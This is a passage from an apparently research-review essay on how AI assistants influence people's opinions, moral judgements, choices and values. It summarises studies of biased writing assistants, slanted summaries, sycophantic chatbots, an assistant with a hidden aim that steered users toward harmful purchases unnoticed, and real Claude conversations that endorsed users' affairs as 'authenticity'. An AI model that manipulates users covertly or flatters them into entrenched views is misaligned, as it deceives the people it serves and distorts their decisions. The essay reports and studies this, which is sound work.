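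Warning people about the bias, before or after the task, made no difference. Mor Naaman, who worked on both studies, told Scientific American that "nothing helped". One likely reason is that people who are warned learn that the assistant is biased, but not what they would have thought without it, so they don't know how far to correct their views. This casts some doubt on the idea that developers could protect users by publishing a system's average effects, although a specific figure might help more than a general warning.

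### Accurate summaries with a slant

The assistants in those studies were told to take a side, which ordinary chatbots usually aren't. In *How latent and prompting biases in AI-generated historical narratives influence opinions*, Shu, Karell and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model's default framing is enough to change opinions. Their 1,912 participants, sampled to resemble the US population, read short accounts of the Seattle general strike of 1919 and a series of student protests in 1968 that led to the first ethnic studies departments.

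Some participants read summaries from Wikipedia. Others read summaries by OpenAI's GPT-4o, which wrote one version as a "historian and teacher" with no political instructions, one with a liberal framing and one with a conservative framing. All the AI versions were factually accurate. Participants then gave their opinions on related issues, such as when strikes are appropriate, and the researchers scored the answers from 1 (extremely conservative) to 5 (extremely liberal).

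| Summary | Average opinion | Difference from Wikipedia (d) |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 3.47 | – |
| GPT-4o, no political instructions | 3.57 | 0.14 |
| GPT-4o, liberal framing | 3.67 | 0.28 |
| GPT-4o, conservative framing | 3.36 | −0.13 |

The default summary moved the average by 0.1 points, the same as if one reader in ten had moved a single step. The liberal version had about twice that effect and influenced readers of every political leaning, while the conservative version reliably moved only conservatives. When Shu and colleagues had GPT-4o summarise similar events without telling it to act as a historian, it still tended towards a liberal framing.

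The default summary is the closest counterpart to the Value Compass experiment, since nobody had asked the model to favour anything. The article doesn't report whether readers noticed the slant or how long its effect lasted. A reader could hardly have noticed it from the text alone without knowing how another writer would have described the strike, and a fact-checker would have found no errors. An evaluator could compare the summary's emphasis with Wikipedia's, but Wikipedia has its own framing and so isn't a neutral standard.

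### Judgements that still differed two weeks later

The co-writing and history studies measured opinions only once. Teng and colleagues measured them again after two weeks, in a much smaller experiment with 53 young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong. Participants rated how immoral eight acts were on a scale from 1 to 9. In one, a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly, and in another, a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler.

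After each rating, participants spoke to a chatbot for five minutes. In four of the eight rounds, the chatbot discussed the act and tried to change the rating. It argued for leniency if the person had rated the act above 5, for strictness if below 5, and in a random direction if exactly 5. In the other four rounds, a neutral chatbot talked about everyday matters, such as whether the person preferred cats or dogs. Participants then rated the act again, and 47 of them rated all eight acts once more after 14 to 16 days.

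| What the chatbot tried to do | Before | Straight after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make the judgement stricter (26 people) | 3.19 | 4.44 | 4.67 |
| Make the judgement more lenient (47 people) | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Nothing (the same 47 people) | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

The reported effect sizes are very large, some above 2, but they exaggerate how far people moved. An effect size divides a change by the spread of the scores, and the researchers had sorted the ratings into high and low groups, which left little spread within each. The lenient shift was about half a point out of 9, and the strict shift was about one and a quarter points.

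Regression to the mean could also have produced some of this. If someone rates an act at 8 partly because of a passing mood, she will probably rate it a little lower next time, whatever anyone tells her. The chatbot nearly always pushed ratings towards the middle, where they would have drifted anyway. The neutral rounds don't reveal this drift, because their average combines high ratings, which would fall, with low ones, which would rise. The drift could also grow over two weeks as people forget their first answers. Teng and colleagues report that additional analyses ruled this explanation out. A replication in which the chatbot chose its direction at random every time would be more convincing.

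The paper describes the changes as shifts in "moral values", but it measured verdicts on particular acts. The same people became stricter about some acts and more lenient about others, which we would not expect if their general standards had changed. Their ratings of acts they had not discussed stayed about the same, although influences in opposite directions might have cancelled out. Even their views on how much punishment the wrongdoers deserved changed only slightly and inconsistently. The chatbot's influence therefore seems to have been mostly limited to the question it had argued about.

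Teng and colleagues conclude that participants were unaware of the attempt to influence them, because participants rated the two chatbots about equally likeable and convincing. Like the ratings in the Value Compass experiment, these ratings can't show whether people noticed, and the researchers don't report asking anyone directly.

### Choices with a harmful option

Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, asked 233 people to make hypothetical decisions and set the best answer to each in advance. Some participants chose products, such as a fitness tracker for someone with a stated budget and needs. Others chose how to respond to an emotional problem, such as criticism at work. Both groups rated four options before and after a conversation of at least ten turns with an assistant based on GPT-4o.

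In each situation, one option suited the person best and three were harmful. The harmful purchases were a product that probably didn't exist, one that exceeded the budget, and one whose low price hid an ongoing subscription. In the emotional situations, the harmful options were withdrawing, venting without trying to solve the problem, and blaming oneself.

A neutral assistant had instructions to act in the user's interest. A second had the hidden aim of steering people to one of the harmful options. It would get 100 points if they chose that option, 50 if they chose another harmful one and none if they chose the best option. A third had the same aim and a list of established manipulation tactics.

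| Outcome | Neutral | Hidden aim | Hidden aim and tactics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switched to a harmful purchase | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Switched to a harmful emotional response | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Mentioned suspicions about the assistant (purchases) | 0% | 13.2% | 28.9% |
| Mentioned suspicions about the assistant (emotional problems) | 2.5% | 8.1% | 9.7% |

These figures come from the paper's results section. Its abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral assistant and 62.3% for the hidden-aim assistant in the purchase decisions, a gap of 26.5 points instead of 33. The effect is large either way. The baseline matters because a substantial minority of the neutral group switched to harmful options without any attempt to manipulate them.

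The list of tactics made the assistant no more effective. It may have made the assistant easier to spot in the purchase decisions. But each group had just under 40 people, so the two percentages correspond to about 11 people and 5, and the difference could easily be due to chance.

Sabour and colleagues did not ask whether people thought the assistant had a hidden motive, so the table counts only those who mentioned it unprompted, and others may have had unreported doubts. Still, at least three quarters of every group described their assistant as helpful, including the groups it was working against. The study did not follow up with participants. They had no money at stake and were choosing for an imaginary person, which may have made them less careful than they would be with their own savings.

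### How large deliberate persuasion can be

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) ran much larger experiments, with almost 77,000 people and 707 political issues. Their most persuasive system moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, and by about 26 points among people who had initially disagreed. In one experiment, between 36% and 42% of the immediate effect remained a month later. Methods that made the systems more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, which left more errors for fact-checkers to find.

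In a June 2026 preprint, *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising donations. Because the donors gave real money, this result is harder to dismiss than one from a hypothetical choice. But it doesn't show whether donors came to care more about the cause or only came to believe that their money would do more good.

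### Reversed answers on principles and issues

Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, compared the two levels within one experiment, though it involved no AI. They studied choice blindness, people's failure to notice that they didn't get what they chose. In the first choice blindness experiment, participants picked the more attractive of two faces, and the researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other one. Participants missed 87% of the swaps at the time, and 70% still went undetected after the experiment, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*.

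Hall and colleagues surveyed 160 people in a park about morality. For 81 of them, the survey covered general principles, such as whether a society should put its citizens' welfare above their personal integrity. For the other 79, it covered current issues to which those principles applied, such as whether governments should be allowed to monitor email to combat crime and terrorism.

The researchers then asked people to read out three of their answers and explain them. By then, a slip of paper with hidden glue had replaced two of the statements with their opposites, so someone who had agreed with banning surveillance now appeared to have agreed with permitting it.

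| When people caught the reversal | General principles | Specific issues |
|---|---|---|
| On reading the statement | 33.8% | 48.6% |
| Only afterwards, when questioned | 10.6% | 1.4% |
| Total | 44.4% | 50.0% |

Hall and colleagues expected people to catch fewer reversals of abstract principles than of specific issues, because principles leave more room for exceptions. They found no difference, however, on a combined measure of detection. People caught more reversed issues straight away, but this was due to participants who described themselves as politically active. Perhaps these participants had argued about the issues before and had a position ready. Everyone else was about as likely to miss a reversed issue as a reversed principle.

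The experiment was too small to show that the two rates are equal. After Hall and colleagues excluded neutral answers and technical failures, 271 reversals remained, or roughly 135 per group. With groups of that size, the difference of 5.6 percentage points has a margin of error of about 12 points. People might catch reversed issues much more often than reversed principles, or slightly less often.

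In both groups, many people defended views they had rejected minutes earlier. Independent raters judged that 53% of all participants had argued unequivocally for the opposite of their original position at least once. Participants missed nearly a third of reversals even when their original answer was at the end of the scale. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing reversals than others.

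But missing a change to a written answer is different from missing a change in one's values. Some participants may have trusted what was on the page more than their memory. When a value has changed, the new answer feels right, so the person has even less reason to object. The results show that people can lose track of both general and specific positions within minutes, but they don't show how often people would miss an AI system's influence on either.

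The face experiment gives another reason not to assume that concrete choices are easier to monitor. Choosing between two photographs is a concrete choice, yet people caught only 30% of the swaps, compared with 44% of the reversed principles. The methods differ too much for an exact comparison. People may keep better track of things they care about, whether general or specific.

### Comparing general aims with concrete choices

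None of these AI experiments measured both a general aim and a concrete choice in the same people and then compared the effects. Rahman and colleagues came closest. They collected value ratings and written advice but did not score the advice. Any comparison therefore has to draw on studies that used different systems, tasks and measures.

Some concrete choices have a right answer, which makes them easier to evaluate. Sabour and colleagues could call a fitness tracker harmful because it cost more than the imaginary buyer could spend. That verdict depends on keeping the buyer's aims fixed. If an assistant had persuaded her that fitness deserved a much larger share of her money, she might have wanted the expensive tracker, and the evaluator could call it a mistake only by referring to her original request. The same method doesn't help an evaluator judge changes to the aims themselves.

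Many specific questions don't have a right answer either. People who agree on all the relevant facts can still disagree about whether the death penalty should be illegal. Even the emotional problems in Sabour and colleagues' study required a judgement, based on research, about which ways of coping generally serve people best. The useful distinction for an evaluator is whether a person's stated needs and the available facts settle the question, which they do for only some concrete questions.

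People also get more feedback on some concrete choices than on others. Buyers find out when a product that doesn't exist never arrives, or when a hidden subscription appears on the next bill. But someone who changes her mind about the death penalty after using a writing assistant may never encounter anything that tests her new view. The argument from deliberation therefore applies much better to comparing aims with purchases than to comparing aims with political opinions. None of the experiments here followed people long enough to observe what they learned from the consequences.

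No one reported measuring later regret either. Sabour and colleagues told all their participants afterwards which options had been best, and could have asked who now wanted to change their choice. A participant who saw that the tracker she chose exceeded the budget would have had a definite reason to change it, but someone who learned that a conversation had made success more important to her might not know whether to regret it. Regret also depends on memory, and participants in the first co-writing study may have misremembered what they used to think.

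The sizes of the effects don't show that general aims are harder to move:

| Study | What changed | Size of the effect | Last measurement | What participants noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Value priorities | d = 0.37 to 0.51 | No detectable difference one task later | No direct question reported |
| Jakesch and colleagues | Opinion on social media | d = 0.19 to 0.22 | Same session | 20% to 34% said the assistant had influenced them |
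| Shu and colleagues | Opinions on social issues | d = 0.14 with no political instructions | Same session | Not reported |
| Teng and colleagues | Verdicts on specific acts | 0.5 to 1.25 points out of 9 | Still present after two weeks | No direct question reported |
| Sabour and colleagues | Choice of a harmful option | 29 to 33 percentage points | Same session | 8% to 29% mentioned suspicions |

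The shift in values was larger, in standard deviations, than the shifts in opinion from the writing assistants and history summaries. This doesn't show that values are easier to change. Rahman and colleagues' participants had a ten-minute conversation about a personal dilemma, whereas Shu and colleagues' participants only read two summaries. Rahman and colleagues also had only 50 people in each group, and small experiments that find an effect tend to overestimate it. The opinion and choice studies in the table used GPT-3, GPT-4o or a 2025 version of ByteDance's Doubao, and current systems may have stronger effects at either level.

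How long a change lasts may depend more on whether someone sets out to change a particular attitude than on how general that attitude is. Teng and colleagues instructed their chatbot to change people's verdicts on specific acts, and the verdicts still differed two weeks later, when people were asked about exactly the same acts. Rahman and colleagues' systems were not meant to change values, and the shift in values faded within minutes, though the last questionnaire followed an unrelated dilemma. Arieli and colleagues' exercise on helping others did aim to strengthen one value, and it still had an effect after four weeks.

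Where it was measured, users were bad at noticing influence at both levels. Most people who wrote with a biased assistant did not recognise its bias, and when Sabour and colleagues' assistants steered people towards harmful options, few voiced any suspicion. Hall and colleagues found no clear difference in detection between principles and issues. These results are evidence against the idea that people reliably notice influence on concrete matters and miss it only when it affects their general aims.

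Evaluators have a clearer advantage over users when the influence concerns a specific opinion. Jakesch and colleagues had independent judges label a sample of the assistant's suggestions, and the judges found that 86% of the complete sentences supported the side the researchers had chosen. Only 10% to 30% of the people using the assistant had considered it unbalanced. The judges had an easier task because they only had to decide which side a sentence took. Still, the result shows that influence on a specific question can leave a record that outsiders can score even when users overlook it.

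When an assistant recommends a harmful purchase, an evaluator could check the advice against the buyer's budget and see from the transcript alone that it was bad. The conversations in the Value Compass experiment are much harder to score this way, because any bias in them may be only in what the assistant emphasizes.

A direct test would measure both levels in the same people. Researchers could randomly assign participants who face a decision like the job offer to one of three conversations. The assistant would argue for taking the job in the first, stress the importance of achievement without mentioning the job in the second, and discuss something unrelated in the third. Participants would then make the decision, complete a values questionnaire, and return two weeks later to make a new choice between achievement and closeness. If the second conversation changed a person's aims, it should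 affect the later choice too, whereas an argument about one job should mainly affect the first choice. The researchers could also ask each group whether their views had changed, how and why, to test whether people are worse at noticing changes in their general aims than in their specific opinions.

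## Experiments on sycophancy: when the system only agrees

In most of the experiments so far, the AI system moved people in a particular direction, which either a researcher chose or the model's own tendencies produced. A sycophantic system would instead support whichever aim the woman with the job offer already favoured. Since it would introduce no new aims, it is less obvious how it could change hers.

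### How agreement could change an aim

People have competing aims, and how much each one matters to them can vary from day to day. Suppose the weight the woman gives to advancement is usually about 0.4 but occasionally rises to 0.6, perhaps after a good week at work. With the scores used earlier, she would take the job only if the weight were above 5/9 (about 0.56). If she consults the system on one of her ambitious days, it agrees with the aim she mentions, and she may sign the contract before the weight falls again. She already had the ambition, but the system helped her act on it when it was unusually strong.

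A system that only agrees also doesn't raise objections that might have tested the user's aim. A sister might ask the user whom she would call after a bad day in the new city, which would remind the user of evenings she was glad to have spent at home. Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) point out in *Alignment Without Understanding* that other people often witness flattery and can question it, but usually only the user sees a sycophantic AI reply. They compare such replies to a "private mirror" that reinforces how people already see themselves.

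Finally, agreement can make her more confident without giving her any new information. Someone who treats an adviser's agreement as evidence should update her belief like this:

odds after = odds before × (chance of agreement if she is right / chance of agreement if she is wrong)

Suppose a user thinks it 60% likely (odds of 1.5 to 1) that she should put her career first. She assumes that a sensible adviser would agree 80% of the time if she were right and 40% of the time if she were wrong. One agreement therefore doubles the odds to 3 to 1, or 75%, and a second raises her confidence to 86%. But a sycophantic system would have agreed either way, so its agreement is not evidence and she should still be at 60%.

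*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) analyses a similar mistake mathematically. In its model, a person states a hypothesis and a chatbot supplies examples that fit it, which the person takes to be a fair sample of reality. She grows more confident but gets no closer to the truth. Her only mistake is about where the examples come from, so this can happen even to someone who is neither biased nor vain.

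In an experiment testing this idea, 557 people had three rounds to guess the rule behind the sequence 2-4-6. The rule was that all three numbers were even. Someone who guessed "increases by 2" might next see 8-10-12, which fits both the guess and the rule. Only 8.4% of people who saw such confirming sequences found the rule, compared with 29.5% of those who saw even numbers chosen without regard to their guess. With an ordinary version of GPT-5.1, 5.9% found the rule, no better than with the confirming chatbot, and people's confidence rose about as much as with a chatbot told to be sycophantic. When the chatbot contradicted people's guesses, 14.1% found the rule, which was not reliably more than with confirming sequences (p = 0.14).

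Unlike the number game, the question of how much weight to give a career may have no right answer. The woman's confidence still matters, because once she feels sure, she has less reason to wait a week or ask her partner what he thinks.

### What a transcript and a questionnaire would show

Imagine she tells the system that she has put other people first for years and wonders whether it is her turn. It replies that admitting this takes courage and that her ambition deserves some room. She says her partner will be hurt, and it answers that people who love each other want each other to grow. When she asks whether she is being selfish, it says a selfish person would never ask.

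A friend who read this exchange would probably find it kind. The system says nothing false about the job and never recommends taking it. But it never asks what she would miss, or what her partner has said about the move. Each time she raises a doubt, it treats the doubt as another reason to approve of her.

An evaluator could learn more by starting a second conversation in which she wonders whether she has neglected her partner for work. If the system praises her devotion to her partner as warmly as it supported her in the first conversation, its support depended on how she opened each one. Naveed and Fain (2026) applied this kind of test to moral verdicts in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, using 1,591 pairs of stories that described the same conflict from opposite sides. GPT-5.4-mini told both sides they were not in the wrong in 25% of pairs, and in 63% when instructed to prioritize agreement.

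A questionnaire before and after the conversation might show only that a user holds an existing value more strongly. If her rating of ambition rises from 5 to 6 on a six-point scale, she could simply have thought the matter through. If she started at 6, her rating can't rise, even if she has stopped doubting that ambition matters.

Group averages can hide the effect completely, because agreement would push people with opposite leanings in opposite directions. To detect it, a study like Rahman and colleagues' would also have to score each person's shift relative to their initial leaning. It would still need a comparison group, because regression to the mean could cancel out a real strengthening of those leanings.

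Researchers need to compare an agreeable conversation with both a challenging one and a neutral one. Comparing it with a challenging conversation, like the one she might have had with her sister, shows what she loses by hearing only agreement. But that comparison can't isolate the effect of agreement itself, which is why the neutral conversation is also needed. For example, if people's confidence rises from 60 to 62 after an agreeable conversation and falls from 60 to 50 after a challenging one, the challenge accounts for 10 of the 12 points between them.

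### Advice about a conflict

In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 AI models endorsed what users had done or planned to do. They tested the models on 3,027 requests for advice, 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly, and 6,560 statements about potentially harmful acts. The endorsement rate was the share of clear verdicts that approved of the user's action.

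In the study by Cheng and colleagues, human advisers endorsed the action in 39% of the advice requests, and the models did so "48% more" on average. The study also used Reddit posts chosen because the community had judged the poster to be in the wrong, and the models sided with the poster in 51% of them. The models also endorsed 47% of the harmful acts. The headline figure that AI endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did seems to be an average of the first two results. It is probably a difference in percentage points, because the community sided with none of the chosen Reddit posters and a relative increase over zero is undefined.

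The paper appeared in *Science* in March 2026. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) had released a preprint under the same title, which gave the figure as 50% and reported two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people. The published version adds a third experiment, for a total of 2,405 people.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined being the person at fault in a conflict from the forum and read a reply that either endorsed or criticised that person's behaviour. In the other, participants spent eight turns discussing a conflict from their own lives with a system that was either sycophantic or not. They then rated, from 1 to 7, how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

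| Experiment | People | Belief in being right, sycophantic minus critical | Willingness to repair, sycophantic minus critical |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, with a warm or machine-like reply | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, with a reply labelled as human or AI | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Real conflict, live conversation | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

The effects were smaller for real conflicts, perhaps because people knew much more about their own situation than the system did. Neither the tone of the reply nor the label reliably changed the effects. In an exploratory analysis of letters to the other person, 50% of the sycophantic group apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the other group. Participants also rated the sycophantic replies 9% to 15% higher in quality, trusted the system more and were more willing to use it again.

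According to Stanford University's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice*, participants rated the sycophantic and critical systems as equally objective. This may be partly because the models rarely told users outright that they were right. When a user admitted pretending to their girlfriend for two years that they were unemployed, the model called this "unconventional" and attributed it to a genuine wish to understand the relationship. However, the equal ratings are weaker evidence that people fail to notice sycophancy than they seem, because each participant used only one kind of system and couldn't compare the two.

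These experiments measured judgements and intentions about one conflict, not values. Someone can care about a friendship as much as before and still decide that the friend should apologise first. Ratings of a single conflict can't establish the change in general outlook that Dan Jurafsky, the study's senior author, described when he told Stanford that sycophancy makes users "more self-centered, more morally dogmatic". The sycophantic replies were less likely to mention the other person's point of view, which could make people less willing to apologise without changing what they value.

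The size of the effects is also hard to interpret because there was no neutral group. Cheng and colleagues say they left one out because readers often took "neutral" replies as approval. The differences in the table therefore combine the effect of endorsement on one group with the effect of criticism on the other.

### Three weeks with an agreeable, neutral or challenging system

*Sycophantic AI Makes Human Interaction Feel More Effortful and Less Satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) included a neutral group. In the longest of its five preregistered studies, the researchers randomly assigned 1,364 US adults to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o, or to no AI. People in the AI groups had 12 conversations over three weeks about personal matters, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep, chosen because uncritical approval could do harm. Because the ordinary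 model tends to agree with users, the researchers made the neutral version by adding a second step that removed validating language from its replies.

People who used the sycophantic version felt more certain of their views than those who used the challenging version, but not reliably more certain than those who used the neutral one. In a separate experiment with 1,099 people, a single sycophantic conversation about a conflict did not make participants blame the other person more, or consider that person's perspective less, than a neutral conversation did. These results suggest that criticism produced part of the difference Cheng and colleagues found, but they aren't conclusive because blame and perspective-taking are different outcomes from willingness to apologise.

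The agreeable system did affect how people regarded it and their friends. Compared with the neutral group, its users had a smaller gap between how inclined they were to ask the AI for personal advice and how inclined they were to ask friends or family (by 0.37 points on a 7-point scale, d = 0.19). This difference appeared early and persisted across all three weeks. Users of the agreeable system were also less satisfied with their social interactions (5.51 compared with 5.70 out of 7) and more inclined to act on the system's advice.

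In another of the studies, which had 592 participants, people who had just talked to the sycophantic version were more likely than the neutral group to feel they had discussed their situation enough (d = 0.26). This could matter for aims if it keeps people from talking to friends and partners, who are the most likely to object. However, the three-week study found no reduction in time spent with others, so its participants still had chances to hear objections.

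Ibrahim and colleagues measured relationships, advice-seeking and certainty, but did not give participants a values questionnaire. They also found that letting people choose doesn't protect them. Of 500 participants who tried all three unlabeled versions, 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one, often because they felt it understood them best.

### Political attitudes

Attitudes are broader than a judgment about one quarrel but narrower than values. *Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 3,285 people on gun control, abortion, immigration and healthcare. According to *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026), participants rated their attitude and their certainty before and after a short conversation, and a control group talked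 about cats and dogs. Sycophantic chatbots made attitudes more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones did the opposite. People saw the sycophantic chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeable ones as highly biased.

The third experiment separated the effects of validation from those of one-sided facts. The facts drove the changes in how extreme and certain people's views were, whereas validation mainly affected how much people enjoyed the conversation. If the same holds for aims, the kind words in the invented exchange would do less to entrench the woman's ambition than a list of eight good reasons to put her career first.

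Naveed and Fain found weaker effects when 200 people discussed three policy questions with different versions of GPT-5.4-mini. Opinions changed in about 37% of discussions, with no reliable difference between versions. Confidence rose by an average of 0.38 points on a five-point scale across all the groups, so an evaluator who studied only the sycophantic group might have blamed sycophancy for the whole rise. Confidence fell in 13.9% of discussions with a version told to judge claims on their merits, compared with 3.6% for the ordinary model. The overall test for differences between versions in how often confidence fell narrowly missed significance after correction (p = 0.056).

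By contrast, a sycophantic model's advice moved people away from their initial leanings on average in one experiment, according to an abstract quoted on the website Human Progress. The 1,500 participants made decisions in 30 settings with advice from the model, which flattered them and offered more considerations on their side. Most of the experts the researchers surveyed had predicted a different result. One possible explanation is that people already know the arguments for their own side, so even a few opposing ones give them new information. The result also makes sycophancy a less obvious explanation for the lack of convergence in DeliberationBench.

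### Persuasion and sycophancy in spoken conversations

A system can flatter someone while arguing against her. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two influences in *The AI's Poker Face*, an experiment with 616 people in the UK. Participants rated feminism on a scale from 0 (has not gone far enough) to 10 (has gone too far), then spoke with GPT-4o for up to 12 minutes. The researchers gave the model one stance, the opposite stance or none, and did not tell it to persuade. A control group recorded their own views instead.

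Relative to the control group, opinions moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the model was assigned that stance, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it was assigned the opposite one. With no assigned stance, the model moved people 0.37 points towards "not far enough". An automated judge classed 98% of those undirected conversations as sycophantic, so a system can be sycophantic in nearly every conversation and still shift its users' opinions in a consistent direction.

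People in sycophantic conversations felt they agreed more with the model, enjoyed the conversation more and found it more persuasive, but their opinions did not move measurably further in either direction.

Sycophancy should push supporters and critics of feminism in opposite directions, so an average shift is a poor test of entrenchment. Frantzi and colleagues ran a more relevant test, checking whether the association depended on people's starting opinions. They found no reliable sign that it did, and the estimate pointed slightly towards moderation.

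However, the researchers did not assign sycophancy at random, and only about one conversation in ten lacked it. The average association has a margin of error of about half a point either way, so an effect as large as the undirected model's 0.37-point shift can't be ruled out. The experiment also measured only one attitude, immediately after the conversation, so it can't show whether anyone's broader values changed.

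### Clarification or entrenchment

Affirmation might also help people express aims they already hold. If the woman grew up in a family that considered ambition selfish, she may never have admitted how much she wants to succeed. A critical reply could lead her to hide it again, while a supportive one could help her state the aim and weigh it against closeness. Her rating of advancement would then rise, just as it would if the system had exaggerated how much advancement matters.

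Support doesn't require endorsement, though. *Position* (2026), a paper on designing language models for users' well-being, argues that training which rewards affirmation teaches models to confuse the two. A system could acknowledge that her ambition is hard to admit without implying that it should take priority. Du and colleagues similarly distinguish empathy, which involves understanding someone's point of view, from agreement that merely pleases them.

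A little evidence counts against the hopeful view. Feeling understood by other people is associated with greater intellectual humility. Ibrahim and colleagues found that users of the sycophantic system felt more understood by it but showed no gain in humility. Humility is not the same as knowing what one wants, so this doesn't rule out clarification.

Researchers could test for this by randomly assigning people who face a choice between career and partner to talk about one or the other first. If affirming conversations help people discover what they already value, both groups should end up giving career about the same weight. If those who began with career finish at 0.60 and those who began with their partner finish at 0.45, that would suggest the system entrenched whatever came up first. A third group talking to a neutral system would show how much of that gap comes from the opening alone.

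Researchers could also compare people's final aims with what they wrote privately weeks earlier and with choices they make weeks later in unrelated situations. If a conversation clarified an aim, that aim should fit both better than the person's first answers did. Measuring confidence would not show whether the aim had been clarified, because people can be as sure of an aim nobody has questioned as of one they have examined. Asking the woman to make the best case for staying would be more informative. If the conversation clarified her aims, she should be able to make a case that her partner would recognise, even if she still decides to go.

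## What records of real use show

Researchers running an experiment choose the topic, the system's instructions and when to measure, but in ordinary life people decide for themselves whether to ask an AI system what matters, and they can keep asking for months. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for signs of harmful influence in about 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Two of the four authors work at Anthropic, which makes Claude.

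### Beliefs, value judgements and actions

Sharma and colleagues call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't true to their own values, or their actions don't fit those values. The paper's example is someone deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI system might convince them that the land is degraded scrub when endangered species live there. It might pressure them, without their realising it, into thinking economic needs should override environmental protection. Or they might ask it to write a public comment and submit one that doesn't express their position. Only the pressure would change their general aims, since in the other two cases they still care about the forest as much as before.

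A transcript rarely shows what a person's values were before the conversation, so the researchers mainly measured the *potential* for distortion, meaning features of a conversation that could lead to it. A doctor has this kind of potential influence over a patient, because she controls access to treatment and shapes how he understands his illness, but she may use it entirely in his interest. The researchers called distortion *actualised* only when something in the transcript indicated that it had occurred.

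The researchers rated potential for value judgements on four levels, according to how far the user hands moral questions to the system. At "none", the AI helps the user clarify her own values and offers several perspectives. At "mild", she occasionally asks for its opinion and it may subtly influence her, but she keeps the final say. At "moderate", she regularly lets it decide what is right or wrong, and at "severe" she does so systematically.

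This scale measures delegation, so it would probably miss the influence that Rahman and colleagues found. Their system was told not to recommend anything, and conversations with such a system come close to the scale's definition of "none". If the woman with the job offer only asks what she should consider, her conversation would probably get the lowest rating, whatever it does to her ambition. A conversation in which she asks twenty times whether she is being selfish and accepts each answer would get a high rating, even if her priorities didn't change.

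### How often it happened

Automated tools read the conversations to protect users' privacy. A small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, first removed conversations with no obvious relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, then rated each of these. Another step grouped similar conversations and summarized each group, using illustrative phrases instead of exact quotations. On a set of 50 conversations, the larger model's ratings matched one person's ratings exactly 74% of the time and were within one level 96% of the time.

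| Kind of distortion | Severe potential, share of all conversations | Actualised distortion, share of all conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | 0.076% | 0.048% |
| Value judgements | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | None detected |
| Actions | Between 0.01% and 0.076%, but less than for value judgements | 0.018% |

The model checked for actualised distortion in every conversation with moderate or severe potential, not only the severe ones, so the second column of percentages is not a subset of the first. The researchers' more detailed analysis covered 7,200 conversations with at least moderate potential for distorted beliefs, 7,883 for value judgements and 13,172 for actions. If those were all such conversations in the sample, each kind made up between 0.5% and 0.9% of it.

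On the same assumption, about 10% of the conversations with potential for distorted beliefs showed signs of actualised distortion, as did about 2% of those with potential for distorted actions. A rate of 2% among the value-judgement conversations would have produced roughly 160 cases, but the model detected none. There were enough relevant conversations for cases to appear, so either people's values hardly ever changed in this way, or such changes seldom leave the kind of sign the model was used to detect.

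The risk was highest in conversations about personal topics. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some kind of distortion, compared with about 5% on society and culture, 5% on health and wellness, and under 1% on software development. Because software accounted for around 40% of all use, the overall average understates the risk for someone who asks Claude about her partner.

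### What people asked Claude to judge

In conversations that could distort users' value judgements, Claude most often judged someone's character, for example by calling a partner "toxic" or "narcissistic". It also told users what to do and declared actions right or wrong. Nearly all these users had asked for a verdict, and few disputed it. The problem usually stayed at the same level throughout, whereas conversations that distorted beliefs tended to escalate as users built on each confirmation.

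Most of these verdicts were about a particular person or act, so they are closer to the moral judgements that Teng and colleagues studied than to general aims. If Claude tells a user that her brother behaved badly, she may think less of him without changing how much she values family.

One group of conversations came closer to general aims. People asked about their spending, careers, dating, social media use and self-improvement, and Claude told them what they "should" and "must" do. According to the summary, users frequently adopted Claude's language and the commitments it prescribed as their own standards. Although this resembles adopting a value, the researchers could not tell whether the users already held those standards, or still held them a month later. They rated these conversations as having only moderate *potential* for distortion.

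In another group of conversations, users were having affairs. Claude described the affairs in terms like "choosing authenticity" and did not ask what the users thought about fidelity or honesty. If a user accepts this description, "authenticity" now covers conduct she would once have called dishonest. This respecifies her aim, in Richardson's sense, and a values questionnaire could miss the change.

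### When a value distortion counts as actualised

Sharma and colleagues counted a value distortion as actualised when the user showed signs of thinking that something had gone wrong, such as regret ("I can't believe I listened to what you said") or resentment at not having followed her own instincts. They acknowledge that their method can detect such a case only if the user expresses this within the same conversation.

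The researchers have good reason to be this strict. A user who writes, "You're right, I've been hiding behind my work," may have given in to a system that sounded confident, or he may have recognised something true about himself. If every such remark counted as distortion, the total would include people whom the conversation had helped, and the researchers would have to decide which new values were wrong. Relying on regret leaves that judgement to the user, which fits their view that people must discover their values for themselves. Regret that a user directly links to the system's advice is also better evidence against the system than general unhappiness about a decision.

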